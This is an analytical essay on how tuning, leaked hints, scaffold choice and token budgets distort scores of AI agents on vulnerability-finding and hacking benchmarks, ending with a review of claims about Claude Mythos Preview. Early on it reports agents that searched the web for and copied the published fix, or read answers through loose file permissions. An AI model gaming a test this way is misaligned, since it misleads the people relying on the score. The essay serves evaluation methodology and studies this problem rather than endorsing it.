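Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe setup problems that can lower or raise scores when agents are tested on repairing known bugs. File permissions can be too strict for the agent to install what it needs, or loose enough for it to read the answer. Time limits can stop an agent before it has tested anything. In several cases, an agent with web access searched for the bug's issue number and copied the published fix. A project's version history can also contain the fix.

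Build instructions are a borderline case. When Le and colleagues told agents how to build and test each project, the share of patches that stopped the known crash rose by about 20% for C and C++ code. It rose much less for Go and Rust, where nearly all projects build the same way and an agent can work out the steps itself. The instructions contain nothing about the bug, but somebody had to write them for each project, and a user with a new C project may not have them.

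Even general repairs can bias a score if the team reads only the failed runs. Suppose three of 40 tasks are too broken to solve, and three others have graders that accept wrong answers. The two kinds of error roughly cancel out. A team that reads only the failed runs will find and fix the first three tasks, which could add 7.5 percentage points to the score, but won't notice the other three.

### How large the error can be

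There is a simple limit on the error if the team chooses all its configurations in advance. Suppose it has m configurations and n tasks, and the tasks are an independent random sample of the kind of task that the claim is about. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that one configuration's score is off by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that any of the m scores is off by that much is at most m times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

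ε = √( ln(2m/0.05) / (2n) )

With 95% probability, every score, including the highest, is within ε of the true success rate. The table gives ε in percentage points for a benchmark as small as BountyBench and one as large as CyberGym.

| Configurations | 40 tasks | 1,507 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 27.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 32.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 36.4 | 5.9 |

The number of tasks affects the error far more than the number of configurations does. The usual error is smaller than these worst-case figures. If 100 equally good configurations each have a true success rate of 50%, the formula for the best of many runs puts the top score on 40 tasks about 20 points too high. But real tasks are rarely independent. BountyBench's 40 flaws come from 25 systems, so a change that suits one system may help on several tasks, and the benchmark protects less against inflated scores than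 40 unrelated tasks would.

The limit fails when each change depends on earlier results. If 100 agents toss a coin to decide whether each of 40 functions contains a flaw, the best will score about 70%. Suppose the team then builds another agent that takes all 100 sets of answers, reverses those from any agent that scored below half, and chooses the majority answer for each function. This agent will score about 90% on average. On new functions it would average 50%, because its answers would still be coin tosses. Its score is therefore about 40 points too high, while the table allows an error of only about 32 points for that many configurations. With 1,507 functions, it would score about 58%, and the error would still exceed the limit.

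The trick works because each score reveals a little about the correct answers, and the vote combines this information. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning contests. A team that tunes an agent does not intend an attack, but it also learns about the answers in every round and uses that information in the next configuration.

One way to correct the formula is to count every configuration the team might have tested if the scores had come out differently, much as Gelman and Loken count the analyses researchers might have run. Suppose a team tests ten configurations in turn, choosing each one using only the earlier total scores. With 40 tasks, a total score can take 41 values, so the tenth configuration is one of up to 41^9, or about 330 trillion. Using that number for m gives a limit of 68 points, which is too large to be useful.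 With 1,507 tasks, the same method gives a limit of 15 points. But a team that reads full run records learns far more than a total score, and then the formula gives no useful limit even with 1,507 tasks.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The team can study its development tasks freely but can reach the held-out tasks only through a program. For each new configuration, the program compares the score on the development tasks with the score on the held-out tasks. If they are close, it returns the development score, so the team learns almost nothing about the held-out tasks. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which warns the team that it has overfitted. After a fixed number of warnings, the held-out set is used up.

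This lets a team check many configurations safely, but it suits large datasets better than most security benchmarks. With 40 held-out tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, so noise large enough to hide the result of one task would also hide most real improvements. The method also works only if nobody reads the records of the held-out runs, but teams get most of their ideas from those records.

### Evidence from outside security

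Researchers have found little of this kind of overfitting in the fields where they have looked hardest for it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections that the field had been reusing for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the gains of later models should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

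Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The public and final scores usually agreed well.

These results are reassuring about reusing a test many times, but less so when the test is used to tune agents. Each image collection had at least 10,000 test images, enough that the formula allows an error of only 2 points for 100 configurations. Most Kaggle contestants saw only a total score. Someone tuning a security agent often has a few dozen tasks, can read why the agent failed a task, and can write a fix into the prompt.

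*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets and that some had none. One leading agent on WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, relied on hand-written rules for particular tasks in the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues argue that held-out tasks should differ from the development tasks as much as the claim about the agent requires. By that standard, a team that claims its agent can find flaws in new software should hold out whole projects, because other bugs from the projects used in development would be too similar.

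Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tracked this kind of overfitting as it happened. AI agents wrote programs to find patterns in DNA and improved them using scores on 15 practice datasets. Smith then scored saved versions of the programs on 53 held-out datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the practice score kept climbing. On the practice data, the agents with the simplest prompt clearly beat the expected best score from 15 independent single tries. On the held-out data, their best program scored 0.874 and the best single try 0.876.

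Smith also used two pools of single tries to test whether picking the highest practice score does harm without any tuning. In one pool, choosing from more tries lowered the average held-out score, but only because the program with the best practice score happened to do very badly on held-out data. In the other, choosing from more tries helped at first and then made no difference. This is weak evidence that selection alone does harm, and the evidence on long tuning is stronger.

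Tuning didn't always spoil the project's results. An earlier program beat a standard tool by 0.039 on 132 datasets, 15 of which had guided its development. Without those 15, its lead was 0.040. Smith estimates that including them had inflated the program's average score by about 0.005. The project covers one problem in biology and had one researcher, so its numbers don't transfer to security, but it shows that tuning can be harmless early in a project and still spoil results later.

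### How much the scaffold can change a security score

Tuning a scaffold can bring large gains for little money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. They raised the agent's score on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises, by more than 40% in relative terms, which would take a score of 50% to just over 70%. Their methods included repeating attempts, allowing longer runs, rewriting the prompt after a failure, and training the model on its own successes.

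An attacker with one target doesn't care whether such changes would work elsewhere. But the gain supports a claim about other targets only if the team tuned the agent on some tasks and scored it on others. Another problem with InterCode CTF is that its exercises are old and public. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found a frontier model revealing leaked solutions on about 14% of them.

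SWE-Test gives a rough idea of how much the choice of scaffold affects scores, even when nobody tunes the scaffold for the test. In each of its 60 main tasks, the agent has to write an input that makes a real C or C++ program take a specified branch. This is only one of the skills involved in finding bugs. The table compares the same models' scores in different scaffolds. Kimi Code and Qwen Coder are the model developers' own coding agents, and Terminus 2 is a general-purpose one.

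| Model | Claude Code | Developer's own scaffold | Terminus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | not tested | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | not tested | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

GLM-5.2 beats DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code and loses to it in Terminus 2, so the choice of scaffold can change which model seems better. Kimi-K2.6 solved far fewer tasks in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code, even though it typically used its tools 242 times per task in Terminus 2 and 68 times in Kimi Code, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the lower scores. Shi and colleagues made only one run per task, which makes small gaps weak evidence, but a gap of 18 successes to none is large.

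The differences show how much the choice of scaffold can affect a score, though they are not evidence of overfitting, because these scaffolds are general coding tools. If choosing among three existing scaffolds can move a model from 0% to 30%, a team that can rewrite every line of its scaffold while watching the score has a very powerful way to raise it.

### Hints that come from knowing the answer

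An evaluator who already knows where a bug is can also make the task easier without changing the scaffold, by giving the agent hints. BountyBench did this deliberately in four steps, giving the agent no information, then the general type of weakness, then the type and the title of the original bug report, and finally the whole report.

Each step raised the scores. With no information, the eight agents together found flaws worth $9,700 in rewards. When they knew the type of weakness, the total was $18,705. The agent built on GPT-4.1 found nothing without help and exploited 55% of the flaws with the full report. Codex with OpenAI's o3 was the best at finding flaws unaided, at 12.5%, but only fourth with the full report, at 47.5%. (The last step also switches from the Detect task to the Exploit task, so the extra information doesn't explain the whole difference.)

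Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard list of weaknesses has fewer than 1,000 types, so a user could give an agent each type in turn. Trying every type instead of giving the agent the right one as a hint would take up to 1,000 times as many runs, and each run for a type of flaw that wasn't there could add false reports.

Feedback can also be a hint. In one version of SWE-Test, the agent could ask how close its latest input had come to the target branch. The evaluators could provide this because they already had an input that worked, which nobody has when searching for an unknown bug. With the feedback, the average score of seven models in Claude Code rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. The weakest, GLM-5.1, rose from 1.7% to 23.3%, while the strongest, Qwen3.8-Max, rose only from 50% to 55%. The feedback therefore hid about a third of the gap between them, and enough help might have hidden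 all of it.

### Small models and Mythos Preview's bugs

Something like this happened in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced the bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test in which AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the relevant code for two of those bugs. All eight found CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take over a machine through its file-sharing service. One model fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, and another worked out most of it.

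Fort concluded that much of the skill needed to analyse such bugs was already widely available, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system. But the models saw only the function that contained the bug, with an explanation of which values came from the network, and the OpenBSD prompt included an instruction to consider the kind of number overflow that caused the problem. In Heelan's first test, o3 had similar but milder help, since he chose which code to show it. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on how the models would perform when searching a whole codebase, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search to such pieces of code anyway.

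A reader then tried the corrected version of the FreeBSD function on one of the models, and it reported a flaw there too. AISLE repeated this with seven models, which found the bug in the faulty code every time but also reported a flaw in the corrected code in 13 of 19 runs. A model that called everything vulnerable would have passed the original test. The models did better than that, because they described the right overflow and worked out how much space was left in the block of memory it overran (96 bytes by most counts, 88 by one). But a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have relied on them to tell whether the code was vulnerable.

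*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, directly tested the difference between recognising a vulnerability and finding one. It gave five models a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times with the whole file and eight times with only the faulty function. The table combines the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and counts runs whose main finding identified the right bug and gave a substantial part of the explanation.

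| Bug | Whole file | Faulty function only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FreeBSD | 2 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Both models were much larger than those in AISLE's test, yet their success still depended almost entirely on being shown one function instead of a whole file. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight runs even when given the function. The whole-file test was also easier than a real search, in which nobody knows which file to open. Semgrep also has an interest in this result, because it sells code-scanning tools and recommends using such tools to pick out suspicious code before a model examines it.

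AISLE's follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, dealt with part of this objection. It describes a simple scanner that checks each file in a project separately. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. Six models found the FreeBSD bug in 13 of 18 runs on the 1,653-line file that contains it, and reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-5.4 found the bug in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test of the same file.

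The numbers are small and the scoring rules differ, but a better scaffold could well explain that gap. The gap could also reflect the team's knowledge of the answer. AISLE had written the scanner's prompts for memory errors in C and C++, which include this bug, and Fort doesn't say whether the team adjusted the prompts after trying them on the bug. The scanner did worse on AISLE's own earlier finds, reliably detecting only a handful of 15 flaws in OpenSSL. The table in the post shows the one it detected most reliably.

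The best evidence in the follow-up comes from previously unknown bugs. AISLE ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and people working with coding assistants checked the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Several were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and an apparent memory error about 26 years old. The scan and all the other experiments together cost under $100. So cheap models in a suitable scaffold can find new bugs in a large codebase. The scan doesn't show that they would have found the bugs Mythos Preview found, because Fort doesn't report where the original FreeBSD bug would have ranked among the hundreds of findings.

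A small independent test suggests that many such bugs are hard to find even with the right file. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, tested other models on nine bugs that Mythos Preview had found, all apparently too recent for those models to have seen in training. The blogger included a bug only if a strong model could recognise it when pointed straight at it. When told only which file to examine, the best models, including GPT-5.5, found four of the nine.

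Each model had one run per bug, so four out of nine is a rough figure. One version of Gemma 4 matched the best score after crashes gave it extra attempts. GPT-5.5 Pro tops the ranking at 50%, but only because it used up its $100 budget after four bugs, two of which it found. The blogger found that full coding agents did no better than a basic scaffold, in contrast to the SWE-Test result. The blogger also argues that naming the file is not a hint, since auditors normally check every file in turn. That is fair for counting finds, but it leaves out the false reports the same model would produce in all the other files.

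An outside test of AISLE's scanner shows how many false reports there can be. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running the scanner on the roughly 50 files of FreeBSD code around the known bug, with two models small enough for a home computer. Both runs failed to report the bug. This was mostly bad luck, because the first model caught it in all 17 repeat scans of the file, and the second model's finding survived review in 11 of 14 repeats. But of the first model's 30 reports in the original run, 29 were false and the other was a different, minor defect.

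clearbluejar read all 30 reports, saw that many described code that no attacker could reach, and added a step that makes the model check for this. On the same 30 reports, the new step left five. This is the tuning loop in miniature, with the improvement measured on the very reports that inspired it. The step is a general one, and it also cut the second model's reports from 21 to four, which is encouraging, although those came from the same 50 files. It kept the known bug in five out of five tries when clearbluejar supplied a correct report of it. The post doesn't say whether the one real defect among the original 30 survived. Running the finished scanner on a different part of the kernel, and checking what it kept and what it threw away, would give a much better estimate of how well the new step works.

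## Where legitimate elicitation ends and overfitting begins

Asking a model to check whether an attacker could reach a flaw, as clearbluejar did, is ordinary good practice, and an evaluator who never tried it could badly underestimate the model. But the same request can inflate a score if the evaluator thought of it while reading the answers. Whether tuning counts as elicitation or overfitting depends on what the evaluator knew at the time and what they later claim.

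### The argument for maximal elicitation

Maximal elicitation means pushing a model's score as high as prompts, tools, training and repeated runs will take it. The argument for doing this in safety tests has three premises:

1. Attackers can retry, and can improve their agents between tries.
2. A safety test should estimate what attackers could achieve with the model.
3. Evaluators who retry and tune will get roughly the results that attackers would get.

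If all three are true, evaluators should retry and tune.

Wei and colleagues defend a version of this argument. They point out that attackers can usually tell when they have succeeded, and that one success can make up for many failures. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, they split 90 hacking exercises into 54 for development and 36 for testing. Training an open model on only 33 of its own successful runs on the development exercises improved its results on the test exercises. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than trying again with the same prompt. For under $36 of computing, they could raise the agent's score from 58% to more than 81%.

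The 58% is a single-run score, while the higher figure allows several tries. Comparing them is fair only if the attacker can retry freely. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to their own computer, from targets that keep a record of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. They allow only one try against the second kind, so the attacker has to do all the tuning somewhere else. An attacker can nearly always retry when searching open-source code for flaws, but often can't when using a flaw against somebody's server.

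It also fails if the evaluator's budget is larger than any attacker's, because attackers can retry, but not as many times as the evaluator. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. A criminal could afford a hundred such runs against a valuable target. Few criminals could match the $1.2 million of model usage that OpenAI spent on the Linux kernel, though an intelligence agency could. The evaluator therefore can't give a single estimate of what an attacker could achieve without specifying which attacker.

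Using answers that an attacker wouldn't have breaks a different premise, that evaluators get roughly the results attackers would get. Attackers can tune as much as they like, but nobody tells them which file contains an undiscovered flaw. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded at web-hacking tasks in 19% of single runs without hints and in 36% when it had the addresses of the vulnerable pages. An evaluator who let those addresses slip into the prompt would nearly double the score, but the higher score wouldn't show how well an attacker would do if they had to find the pages. Wei and colleagues ruled out outside information for a related reason, that it obscures whether the danger comes from the model or from the information.

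### Bounding an attacker or estimating typical performance

Someone who wants an upper bound on what a human attacker could get out of a model needs testers with at least as much skill, time and computing power as that attacker. Ten specialists working for a month can plausibly stand in for a lone criminal, but not for everyone who might download an open model over the next five years. AISI considers attackers' technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing when it plans its elicitation experiments.

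To measure a model's typical performance, an evaluator should copy an ordinary user's prompts, budget and number of tries. For o3 on Heelan's bug, typical performance is 8% if users scan once. An attacker who can pay for 50 runs and check the results has up to about a 98% chance of finding the bug. An evaluator who reports the 98% to a company planning a single scan overstates what the company should expect, even if the elicitation was flawless.

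Estimating typical performance still takes some elicitation. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off half the instructions, the score reflects neither what an attacker could do nor what a customer would get.

### What the guidance recommends

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an elicitation procedure in 2024 that later guidance has built on. Evaluators first run the agent on a development set and sort its failures into spurious and real. Spurious failures, such as refusals or prompts garbled by the scaffold, reveal little about ability, so evaluators can correct them even during the final test. Evaluators should try to fix real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, on the development set, but must not correct any that appear in the final test.

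Failures are hard to classify when they have an easy fix that might not help elsewhere, such as a browsing tool misreading one particular website. METR lets evaluators either patch these during the final test or treat them like real failures, so two careful teams could get different scores from the same runs. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate ability if evaluators wrongly call a failure spurious, and underestimate it if they miss a limitation that someone else could easily fix.

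METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign of overfitting. When this happens, it suggests trying a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks, since the tuning may have made the agent worse at other tasks. When METR studied how much elicitation helps, it measured the gains on new tasks because the old tasks had influenced its scaffold.

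AISI's protocol has similar safeguards. Researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot, and keep test material from leaking into development. They also record experiments that didn't help, but the stated reason is to stop colleagues from repeating the work, so outsiders may never see the records.

In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance for public comment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* built on that draft in July. The network's members are nine countries, including the US and the UK, and the European Union. It warns that elicitation can go wrong in either direction, by leaving abilities hidden or by overfitting. Its main remedy is to divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

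| Set | Suggested size | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading the results |
| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Improving prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | The final score only |

The network calls tuning and scoring on the same tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and why they chose the final one.

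These proportions work badly for many security benchmarks. A benchmark with 40 tasks would have only 8 to 12 left for the final score. If the agent solves half of such tasks, the standard error would be 14 to 18 percentage points, so an honest score could easily be too noisy to be useful. The network does describe the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each set matters more. Wei and colleagues kept 40% of their exercises for testing, which seems a better choice for a small benchmark. (The document formally leaves out tests of agents, which covers most work on finding vulnerabilities, but notes that many of its practices apply to them too.)

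### Four conditions for a tuned score

The guidance points towards four conditions that a tuned score should meet:

1. The gain carries over to targets that the team did not use for tuning.
2. No step relies on knowing the answer.
3. The team decided how to select its result before seeing the results.
4. The team states its budget, and the budget matches the claim.

The condition that improvements carry over to new targets would rule out some legitimate methods if read too literally. When Wei and colleagues' agent failed an exercise, it wrote itself a new prompt for that exercise. The new prompt would be useless on any other target, but a real attacker could do the same thing. Only the procedure has to carry over, so rewriting prompts should still beat plain retries when the agent starts afresh on a new target.

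The condition about answers is still needed when a team uses held-out tasks. Suppose the team tells its agent which function contains the flaw in every task, including the held-out ones. The gain will carry over fully to those, because someone who knows the answer supplies the hint each time. It will disappear only when the agent searches code whose flaws nobody knows.

Hints vary widely in how much they help, so evaluators can't assume that a small hint is harmless or a large one decisive. In *AgentCyberRange*'s tests of moving through a network after breaking in, a map of the network did not raise the average success rate, but adding hints about the vulnerabilities raised it by 13 points.

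*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) shows why it matters how a team selects the result it reports. It compares written procedures, known as skills, that tell a coding agent how to look for bugs in the Linux kernel. The share of fully correct results ranged from 3% with the worst procedure to 15.75% with the best. Some procedures really were better, since several of the leading ones told the agent to collect many suspected bugs and then verify each. But the top five were within 1.25 percentage points of one another, so luck may well have decided which came first. A team reporting the best procedure's score could use half of the bugs to choose the procedure and the other half to score it.

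A token budget can be too small or too large for the claim it is meant to support. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its set of short hacking challenges needed at least 10 million tokens, so stopping every run at 2 million would not establish the model's limit. If the claim is about what a user gets from a quick scan, a budget of 50 million tokens is too large to measure it.

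Wei and colleagues' experiment meets most of these conditions. They trained the model on separate exercises, used no outside answers and set a clear budget. But for each method, they reported the point within that budget that scored best on the test exercises. Each of the 36 exercises is worth almost 3 points, so a little luck could have added several points to the reported gain, though it is unlikely to account for a rise of more than 20 points.

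### Six hard cases

Running a model a thousand times with a crash detector is legitimate if the claim is about what a search can find on a given budget. Any attacker can use a crash detector too. In the OpenBSD search, Carlini and colleagues used a short prompt that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, an attacker could run the same search on a private copy, and the researchers published the total cost.

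The best objection is that a crash detector can confirm a bug without showing that it is a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser, and all of them were real. Anthropic counts 22 vulnerabilities from that project and acknowledges that some of the reports turned out not to matter for security. So a thousand runs and a crash detector can support a claim about bugs, but a claim about vulnerabilities needs another check. The Firefox result is also weak evidence about logic bugs.

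If the team names the type of bug in the prompt because it knows the answer, the result doesn't measure discovery. On BountyBench, this hint nearly doubled the value of the flaws that agents found. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gives agents only a type of weakness and asks which files contain it, on the grounds that the type reveals nothing specific to the project. The type gives no location, but it does tell the agent that the code contains a flaw of that type, which somebody auditing new code wouldn't know.

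A defender of the hint can reply that many human bug hunters specialise in one type of flaw and look for it everywhere. An agent can do the same, and its score is fair as long as it includes all the programs where that type was absent. Trying all of the nearly 1,000 types would cost up to $10,000 per program at $10 a run. Trying only the 27 types covered by BountyBench's tasks would cost $270, but a team would know which 27 to try only from the benchmark.

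The choice of bug type also affects the score. In the Linux kernel study, agents got nearly 40% of results fully right for memory errors that write outside the allotted space, but under 5% for six of the ten types. A team that chose which type to specialise in after seeing those results would be selecting its best score.

Counting a task as solved if any of several agents solved it can overstate what one agent can do. In BountyBench, the best single agent solved 12.5% of the 40 Detect tasks, and the eight agents had 13 successes between them. Their combined score would be 32.5% if no two agents solved the same task, and 12.5% if the other agents solved only tasks that the best one also solved. Whatever the true figure, it would be wrong to report it as the score of "an AI agent", because it combines the results of eight agents and allows up to 24 attempts per task.

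The $9,700 total that Zhang and colleagues report for unaided detection has the same problem. It is the sum of the eight agents' separate totals, so any flaw that two agents found counts twice.

This objection is strong because attackers can use several models, and AISLE's tests suggest that a mix of cheap models can be better value than repeated runs of the strongest model. The combined score fairly measures what the mix can do if a team runs every model on every task, reports the total cost, and has an oracle to identify the real vulnerabilities.

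METR's procedure deliberately corrects faults that lower the score more readily than faults that raise it. Evaluators can fix a spurious failure or count it as a success, but they should rerun a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or a new trial with humans shows that the task has become much easier. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a dangerous model to look weak could dismiss its successes as flukes.

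This is acceptable for ruling out danger but not for comparing products. Suppose faults in the scaffold spoil six of 40 tasks, and the agent solves 17 of the other 34.

| Treatment of the six spoiled tasks | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Leave them as failures | 42.5% |
| Fix the faults and rerun, if these tasks are as hard as the rest | about 50% |
| Count them as successes | 57.5% |

A safety team can reasonably use the 57.5% as a cautious figure, but a company that advertised it would be claiming successes that never happened. If checking every success for grading errors takes too much work, a team can check a random sample and estimate the error from that.

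**Dropping broken tasks after seeing the results.** Wei and colleagues excluded ten unsolvable exercises from an original set of 100. This raises the score of an agent that solves 45 exercises from 45% to 50%. The higher figure is better because nobody could have solved the excluded ten.

Finding broken tasks before testing would be cleaner, but often someone discovers the fault only because an agent failed. Excluding a task after a failure can therefore be fair, but not if the team investigates only its own agent's failures. A task should be removed for every model, including any that passed it, if a known correct solution no longer works. If the team also publishes the score on the full set, readers can see how much the exclusions changed the result (26 points in 0sec's case).

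**Tuning on one codebase and then searching it for new bugs.** Anthropic started its Firefox project by testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce old vulnerabilities in earlier versions of the browser. It reproduced many, but may have remembered some from its training data. Anthropic then had it search the current version, where it found the 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, after scanning nearly 6,000 files.

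If another team tuned its prompts on the old bugs before starting a search like this, that would be legitimate for a claim about Firefox. The new bugs are unseen targets, nobody could have leaked the answers, and both attackers and Mozilla would have good reason to prepare the same way. But the search wouldn't support a claim about software in general, because the agent could do much worse on a different program. Firefox's programmers may repeat the same kinds of mistake, and the team will have learned how to build and test this particular browser.

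### Which error is worse

A developer that wants to rule out danger should worry most about a score that is too low. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a risk threshold. Overestimating the model may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but underestimating it may lead the developer to release a dangerous model, which it can't take back if it has published the weights.

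Even leaked answers can help show what a model can't do, although they make its successes hard to interpret. If a model can't exploit a flaw even when told the file, the function and the type of bug, an attacker using it without those hints is unlikely to do better with the same tools and budget.

Overfitting can also make a safety team underestimate a model's skill. When Wei and colleagues trained their model for ten passes instead of five over its 33 successful runs, its single-run score on the development exercises went up, but its answers became less varied and it became less likely to succeed at least once in many tries. An attacker with a less heavily tuned agent could therefore beat the safety team's result. Smith's DNA programs likewise got worse on new data as their practice scores rose. So safety teams need held-out tasks even if they don't mind a score that is somewhat too high.

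Overestimates also have downsides for safety. A developer might withhold a model that defenders could have used to find and fix flaws. And if every model scores 90% because the prompts contain hints, evaluators can't tell which one deserves the most attention.

A vendor, by contrast, benefits from a high score because it helps sell the product. If the score is too high, the customer misses flaws and wastes hours on review. It makes sense to ask a vendor to show that its score isn't too high and a developer claiming safety to show that its score isn't too low, even if they used the same benchmark.

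Trend lines can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled human would need, and tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens lifts the estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. That is nearly three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the earlier rate, with no change to the models. Someone who compared last year's models on the small budget with this year's on the large one would mistake the effect of the larger budget for progress in AI. The same would happen if evaluators put more effort into prompts and scaffolds each year.

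Keeping the token budget fixed solves this problem but can hide real progress. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so for models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Each trend is a fair estimate for people who would use that many tokens, but the large-budget estimates are less certain. Another AISI analysis says the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

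AISI recommends publishing a curve that shows the score at every budget. A safety team can then see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, and a buyer can look up the score at their own budget. But if the evaluators tuned their prompts on the test tasks, the whole curve may be too high.

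## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, judged it too dangerous for general release, and offered it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic claimed that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, "many of them critical", in every major operating system and web browser. Critics called this marketing. The dispute is a good test of the problems described so far because Anthropic published a lot about its methods, and its claims can now be checked against seven months of records since the announcement.

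| Claim in April 2026 | How it looks in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The model had found thousands of real flaws | Weakly supported at the time, but probably true |
| Over a thousand of them were critical | Probably overstated for open-source software, unknown for the rest |
| It wrote 181 working Firefox exploits | True of successful runs, misleading as a count of different exploits |
| It was far better than earlier models at writing exploits | Not overstated |
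| It was far better at finding flaws | Unclear for a fixed budget |
| It found flaws in every major operating system and browser | Outsiders can check only part of this |

### How Anthropic searched

Carlini and colleagues searched other programs the same way they had searched OpenBSD, running Mythos Preview in Claude Code with a short request to find a vulnerability. Each agent focused on a different file so that hundreds of agents wouldn't keep reporting the same bug. An agent that found a bug also supplied an input to demonstrate it.

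To decide where to start, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined constants might get a 1, while one that processed data from the internet might get a 5. Once the agents had finished, another Mythos Preview agent read each report and judged whether the bug was "real and interesting". Anthropic sorted the reports that passed and sent the most severe to outside security contractors, who checked them before anyone reported the bugs to the software's maintainers.

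This method does not depend on knowing the answers in advance. Most of the bugs were memory errors, which a crash detector can confirm almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that logic bugs have no such check. If a second copy of the same model reviews them, it may repeat the first one's mistakes. The human contractors saw the most severe reports first, so the reports they checked were not a random sample of everything the model found.

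### Extrapolating from 198 reviews

By April the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the other findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details.

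A random sample of 198 reports would be large enough to put the true rate of agreement between about 84% and 93%. But Carlini and colleagues don't explain how the 198 were chosen, and their procedure favoured severe findings, so the rate could easily be different for the thousands of unreviewed reports.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gave a less favorable result. Reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the April rate of exact agreement had held, they would have confirmed at least 89% at that severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical. It estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed as such, over a third fewer than the model's ratings implied.

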